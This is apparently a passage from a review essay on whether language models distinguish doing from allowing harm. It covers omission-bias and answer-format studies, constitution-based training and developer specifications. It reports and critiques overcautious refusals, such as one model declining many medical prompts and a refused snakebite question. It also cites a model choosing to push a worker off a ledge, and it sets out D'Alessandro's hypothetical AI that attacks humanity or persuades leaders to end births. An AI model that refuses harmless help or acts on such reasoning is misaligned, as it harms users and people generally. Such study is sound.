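Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test from 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a car has badly injured a deer. In the first version, the model must decide whether to give a waiting friend permission to put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to put it down, and the model must decide whether to stop him. Answering "no" both times shows a preference for inaction, whatever happens to the deer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model answered "no" both times, answered "yes" both times, or favoured the same outcome both times.

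| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

The numbers after the names are model sizes in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training. The larger model in each family was less biased towards inaction. These rates overstate how often the bias appears in general, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Double refusals averaged about 30 per cent on those scenarios, but about 17 per cent on a random sample from the full pool.

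Answering "no" twice is not always a mistake. Someone could reasonably think that they should not have an animal killed but need not interfere with a friend who is about to do it. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure does not show whether acting or refraining is better. But in Rockslide, the constraint would normally lead to one "no" and one "yes". A deontologist would refuse to drive over the person on the road and would probably stop anyone else who was about to do it. A model that answers "no" twice would also refuse to drive over the person, but it would not stop someone else from doing so.

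### Separating the judgement from the word "no"

Another weakness of Lee and colleagues' test is that "no" means doing nothing in both versions of each question, so a model that simply favours the word "no" gets the same score as one that favours inaction.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how large the effect of the answer format can be. Huang put twenty dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials, asking sometimes whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model supports the option with the better consequences when "yes" expresses that support, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

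*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋.

Here *z* estimates the model's judgement and *b* estimates the bias from the answer format. If *p*₊ is 0.4 and *p*₋ is 0.9, then *z* is 0.3 and *b* is −0.5. The model leans towards the option with better consequences but is strongly biased towards answering "no".

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, had a *b* of −0.91, close to the maximum. Huang traced −0.70 of this to the word and −0.21 to the order of the printed options. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whichever label expressed it. Requesting more reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others.

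*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. This is a reason to doubt claims that better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, by asking each of them about the trolley and footbridge cases in 1,000 separate requests. Repeating a question reduces random error but can't remove bias caused by its wording.

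Huang's remedy is to let models answer in their own words. Of 23,035 such answers, 97.5 per cent were clear enough for two other models to classify as choosing one option, and those two models agreed on 99.3 per cent of the answers that both scored. This seems a better way to learn what a model would recommend in Rockslide than asking for a yes or no.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking a model to reason first, or to state a moral principle first, also reduced double refusals on average. Asking it for a tentative answer and then a counterargument increased them, perhaps because the model then defended its first answer. But the prompts that reduced double refusals also made models more likely to say "yes" both times, so part of the improvement was a shift from one bias to its opposite.

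### When refusing counts as a choice

A model may decline to answer a dilemma, so researchers have to decide how to score refusals. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers asked it again to pick one of the options. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, instead count a refusal as choosing whatever would happen if the model did nothing. This is sensible for a machine in charge of something, since the five die if it refuses to decide, just as they would if it chose not to act, but less sensible for a chatbot that won't discuss an imaginary killing. Singh and colleagues also count an answer as inaction when their software can't read it, which could make a badly formatted answer look like a moral position.

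The researchers gave 90 dilemmas to ten small and medium-sized models, first without moral guidance and then with a ranked list of rules. One ranking puts reducing harm to humans first, followed by animals and then robots. Another puts avoiding direct physical harm to a human above reducing the number of humans harmed. Each rule counts for more in the score than all the rules below it combined. In the simplest version, three rules have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so a model that breaks only the first rule scores 3/7, and one that keeps only the first scores 4/7.

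Without guidance, nine of the ten models scored highest on a ranking that put avoiding direct harm first. Singh and colleagues call this a deontological default, but warn that scores on different rankings are not comparable, because ordinary safety training makes some rankings easier to satisfy than others. The models' choices in individual cases are better evidence. All ten models pulled a lever to divert a trolley from five people to one in more than 90 per cent of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone onto the tracks, nine of them usually did nothing, even when told to minimise deaths. They were also very reluctant to throw a person out of an overcrowded lifeboat or take a healthy patient's organs.

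This pattern resembles the common human verdicts, but it doesn't show which principle, if any, the models follow. A model that had learned only the doctrine of double effect could give the same answers in the footbridge and organ cases, so Rockslide would be a better test.

The models may also have learned to avoid descriptions of violence without learning any principle. In one dilemma, a fire threatened a maintenance worker and four prototype robots. Command R 7B had instructions to put humans first, but it chose to push the worker off a ledge to save the robots, and explained that the robots could help rescue humans later. Every model had cases like this, in which its choice conflicted with the ranking both before and after it received the ranking. These cases made up between 14.0 and 27.4 per cent of the combinations tested.

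Nine of the ten models each refused fewer than 2.6 per cent of prompts. The other, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused 19.0 per cent of all prompts and 28.9 per cent of medical ones. Singh and colleagues write that such refusals passively select the worst outcome in each scenario. That is true if only the number of deaths matters, which deontologists deny in the transplant case. The better objection is that this model refuses so often that it probably doesn't distinguish the transplant case from cases where acting would wrong nobody.

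### Training a model on written principles

Developers can also try to teach models the distinction between doing and allowing harm directly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four constitutions, which are lists of principles for a model to follow. One was based on deontology, one on consequentialism and one on virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to obey humans and serve their goals. Article VI of the deontological constitution gives causing harm more moral weight than allowing it.

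The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90 per cent of harmful requests. A larger model criticised and rewrote its answers according to one of the constitutions, for example by replacing advice on how to ruin a colleague's reputation with a refusal. The researchers then trained a copy of the small model on 1,000 examples, half of them rewritten answers to harmful requests.

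All four constitutions made the model much safer, even when the harmful requests in the training set concerned only harassment or illegal acts. The deontological and consequentialist versions did about equally well on a broad safety test, which is unsurprising because both theories condemn spreading rumours about a colleague. The obedient version was the least safe.

Training also changed which moral statements the models endorsed. On 360 questions about moral beliefs, the deontological models agreed more with deontological statements than the consequentialist models did, including statements about following rules whatever the consequences. But the study did not test whether models that agree with such statements would choose to let five people die. It also can't isolate the effect of Article VI, because the constitution had nine other articles. Two of those favor different choices in Rockslide-type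 dilemmas with higher stakes. Article II forbids intentionally harming innocent people whatever the cost, while Article X allows exceptions in catastrophes.

### What developers ask for

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 draws something close to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Anthropic wants Claude to take special responsibility for not causing harm itself. It distinguishes this from stepping in to prevent harm that nobody has asked Claude to address, which it thinks Claude's role should limit in many ways. For instance, it asks Claude, at least for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. It also wants Claude to be more careful about harm Claude does directly than about harm that other people freely choose to do with Claude's help.

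Most of the document relies on Claude's judgement, but it also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These limits restrict Claude's own actions rather than giving it goals to promote, so Claude must not help make a biological weapon but is not required to prevent others from making one. Claude can therefore always satisfy all the limits at once by refusing.

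This approach avoids the problem with Asimov's First Law, which a robot in Rockslide cannot obey. It works because a model, unlike a car whose brakes have failed, can nearly always refuse. But refusing can itself do harm once a task is under way, for example if a model stops halfway through transferring a hospital's patient records.

Anthropic does not treat refusal as automatically safe in other respects, and the constitution includes a small duty to help. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should at least refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the company deploying it has restricted it to other subjects. This duty rarely conflicts with the rule against doing harm, because giving someone an emergency number hardly ever hurts anyone else.

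OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, starts from faithfulness to what people intend. Its other main values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the spec, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. Minimising harm might on its own favour one death over five, but a model must also stay within those boundaries, so its conduct in Rockslide would depend on whether one of them prohibited the killing.

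Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. A model driving a rescue vehicle under a rule against hitting people would therefore have to abandon the rescue if it could not complete it without hitting someone. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027.

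The Microsoft draft protects the person on the road only if someone has written a rule to that effect. Anthropic's text gives Claude a reason to avoid running people over even without such a rule, which is an advantage, but a model with its own view of what counts as harm is also harder to predict.

### Reasons to favour refusing, and who pays for it

Anthropic's reasons for this caution are mostly practical. Claude often can't check who it is talking to or find out more about the situation. People invent emergencies to make it misbehave. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so one bad policy can cause harm in many places at once. As long as nobody can reliably verify an AI's values, people need to be able to notice and correct what it does.

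Manipulation alone can make a strong case for refusing. Suppose people tell a model that five lives depend on an action that will certainly kill one person, and the model cannot tell true stories from false ones. If a fraction *q* of the stories are true, acting on every story saves 5*q* lives on average for each person it kills. It costs lives overall whenever

5*q* < 1, or *q* < 1/5.

If the model acts on 100 stories and 10 are true, it kills 100 people and saves 50. People would probably also invent more stories once they learned that the model acted on them.

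A consequentialist could accept all of these practical arguments. They support a rule of refusing only while models are easy to deceive and hard to supervise, whereas the constraint against doing harm applies even when the model knows that the story is true. A developer who relies only on the practical arguments should expect to relax the rule as models and the means of checking them improve, while one who accepts the constraint should expect to keep the rule, at least for cases like Rockslide.

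The people whom a model refuses to help bear the consequences of this caution. Suppose someone far from a hospital asks how to treat a snakebite, and the model declines because medical advice can be dangerous. The model did not cause the injury, but a careful answer would harm nobody, so the constraint against harming people does not justify the refusal. Scale also matters for refusals, because a model that refuses one such question will probably refuse thousands.

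Developers can therefore face a choice between one life and five even when no single conversation involves such a choice. Suppose that answering a type of drug question would save five people from accidental overdoses but help one user poison somebody. The killing would be the poisoner's choice, not the developer's, so the case against answering is weaker than the case against driving on in Rockslide. It still has some force, because the developer would be supplying the means. Giving users dosing limits but no instructions for hiding a drug might save most of the five without helping the poisoner much.

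### Would a constraint make a powerful system safe?

D'Alessandro argues that a rule against harming people may not make a much more capable AI safe. He calls an AI safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and concentrates on extreme cases such as human extinction. An AI can be safe without being moral, such as a rude chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can use. An AI that faithfully follows a respectable moral theory could still be dangerous, even if it is moral by that theory's standards. When safety and morality conflict and the risks are catastrophic, D'Alessandro thinks designers should put safety first, because extinction is irreversible and nobody can be sure that the theory is right or that the AI has understood it.

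D'Alessandro's main example starts from a form of moderate deontology that gives harms much more weight than benefits. Having a child causes both the pains and the pleasures of that child's life. If causing pain counts as harming and causing pleasure counts as benefiting, then having a child is wrong unless the pleasures are far greater than the pains. With harms weighted five to one, it would be wrong to create a life containing four times as much good as bad. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from the more pessimistic premise that most lives are very bad, which D'Alessandro's argument doesn't need.

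An AI that accepted this argument might simply refuse to help anyone have children. Most deontologists think each agent must avoid violating constraints itself, but is not required to minimise violations by everyone, so the AI would not be justified in killing people to stop them reproducing. But D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI could still become dangerous.

The first way concerns the AI's own future conduct. Some philosophers hold that an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a larger one later. If the AI expected people to use it to settle other galaxies, it might judge that getting rid of about 10¹⁰ people now was a smaller wrong than helping to create 10²³ or more later, and attack. The second way is to persuade people to stop having children, which needs no violence. If the AI were extremely good at persuasion, it might need to convince only a few leaders.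 Some deontologists would object if it used manipulation, but D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and very skilful argument.

The wording of Anthropic's absolute limits blocks the first route. Claude must keep to them now even if it predicts that this will lead someone to retrain it to break them later. Persuasion is harder to rule out, because the AI would be arguing for something it thought right and nobody would have to die. Still, D'Alessandro's scenario requires an AI that follows a controversial argument all the way to extinction. Most people would reject their moral theory if they found that it led there. D'Alessandro recognises this, but thinks we can't rely on an AI to have the same common sense.

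D'Alessandro thinks that adding strict safety rules on top of a moral theory does not easily solve the problem. A total ban on risky acts has the same difficulties with small probabilities as other absolute rules. The rules may also conflict with the theory, if the theory requires the AI to promote childlessness and the rules forbid it. Designers could instead reduce the weight on harm, say from five to two. That would permit many more births, but it would also permit driving on in Rockslide, since 5 is more than 2 × 1. In general, he argues, the closer the weights are to equal, the more the theory resembles consequentialism.

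Ignoring the number of people at stake altogether would be worse. Some deontologists deny that there is more reason to save many people than to save few. One proposal for choosing between groups is a lottery weighted by the size of each. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, this lottery would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

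### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill (2021) argue that the usual deontological principles seem to forbid almost everything. Suppose you drive to the shops and delay other drivers by a few seconds. Small delays can change when people conceive children, and therefore which children they have. Those children go on to affect others, and so do their descendants. Over the centuries, your trip will have helped to cause a vast number of deaths and to prevent a vast number of others.

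A consequentialist can ignore the two numbers if they are about equal, but a deontologist apparently can't. Suppose the trip causes 1,000 early deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If harm done has a weight of 5, the deaths it causes count as 5,000 against a benefit of 1,000. Just as many people may die if you stay at home, but you will only have allowed those deaths, so it seems that you should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill don't recommend this. They want deontologists either to revise their principles or to accept that improving the distant future matters enormously.

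A language model might change who is born even by refusing a request, because a user who reads a refusal spends the next few minutes differently from one who gets an answer. A model could avoid such effects only by never replying, and switching it off would also change its users' days. If the argument works, a model that acted on it might try to minimize its influence, and its owners would probably replace it.

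Charlotte Unruh replied to the paralysis argument in 2023 by limiting the constraint against doing harm. She argues that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when an act increases somebody's risk of harm, judged in advance. Before you leave for the shops, nobody has grounds to think that the trip will make their distant future more dangerous than your staying at home would. The far-off deaths it might cause therefore carry no extra weight, and you may go. Driving on in Rockslide is different, because it takes the person on the road from safety to almost certain death. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's answer is correct.

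It does not clearly answer his argument about having children. A child who is never born faces no risk, so whether conceiving a child increases anyone's risk depends on whether existing can be compared with not existing. Someone who thinks the comparison makes sense and that birth exposes a person to harm could accept Unruh's principle and still worry about an AI that opposed all births.

Unruh's principle gives different answers for a machine depending on when risk is judged. If all six people are equally likely to end up in any position when the designer writes the program, a program that makes the car drive on in Rockslide increases nobody's risk. The death of the one would then carry no extra weight, and five deaths would outweigh it. But once the car reaches the person on the road, driving on increases that person's risk enormously, and the constraint applies in full. A defender of the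 constraint who accepts Unruh's reply therefore has to explain why risk should be judged at the later moment, even though the designer made the decision at the earlier one.
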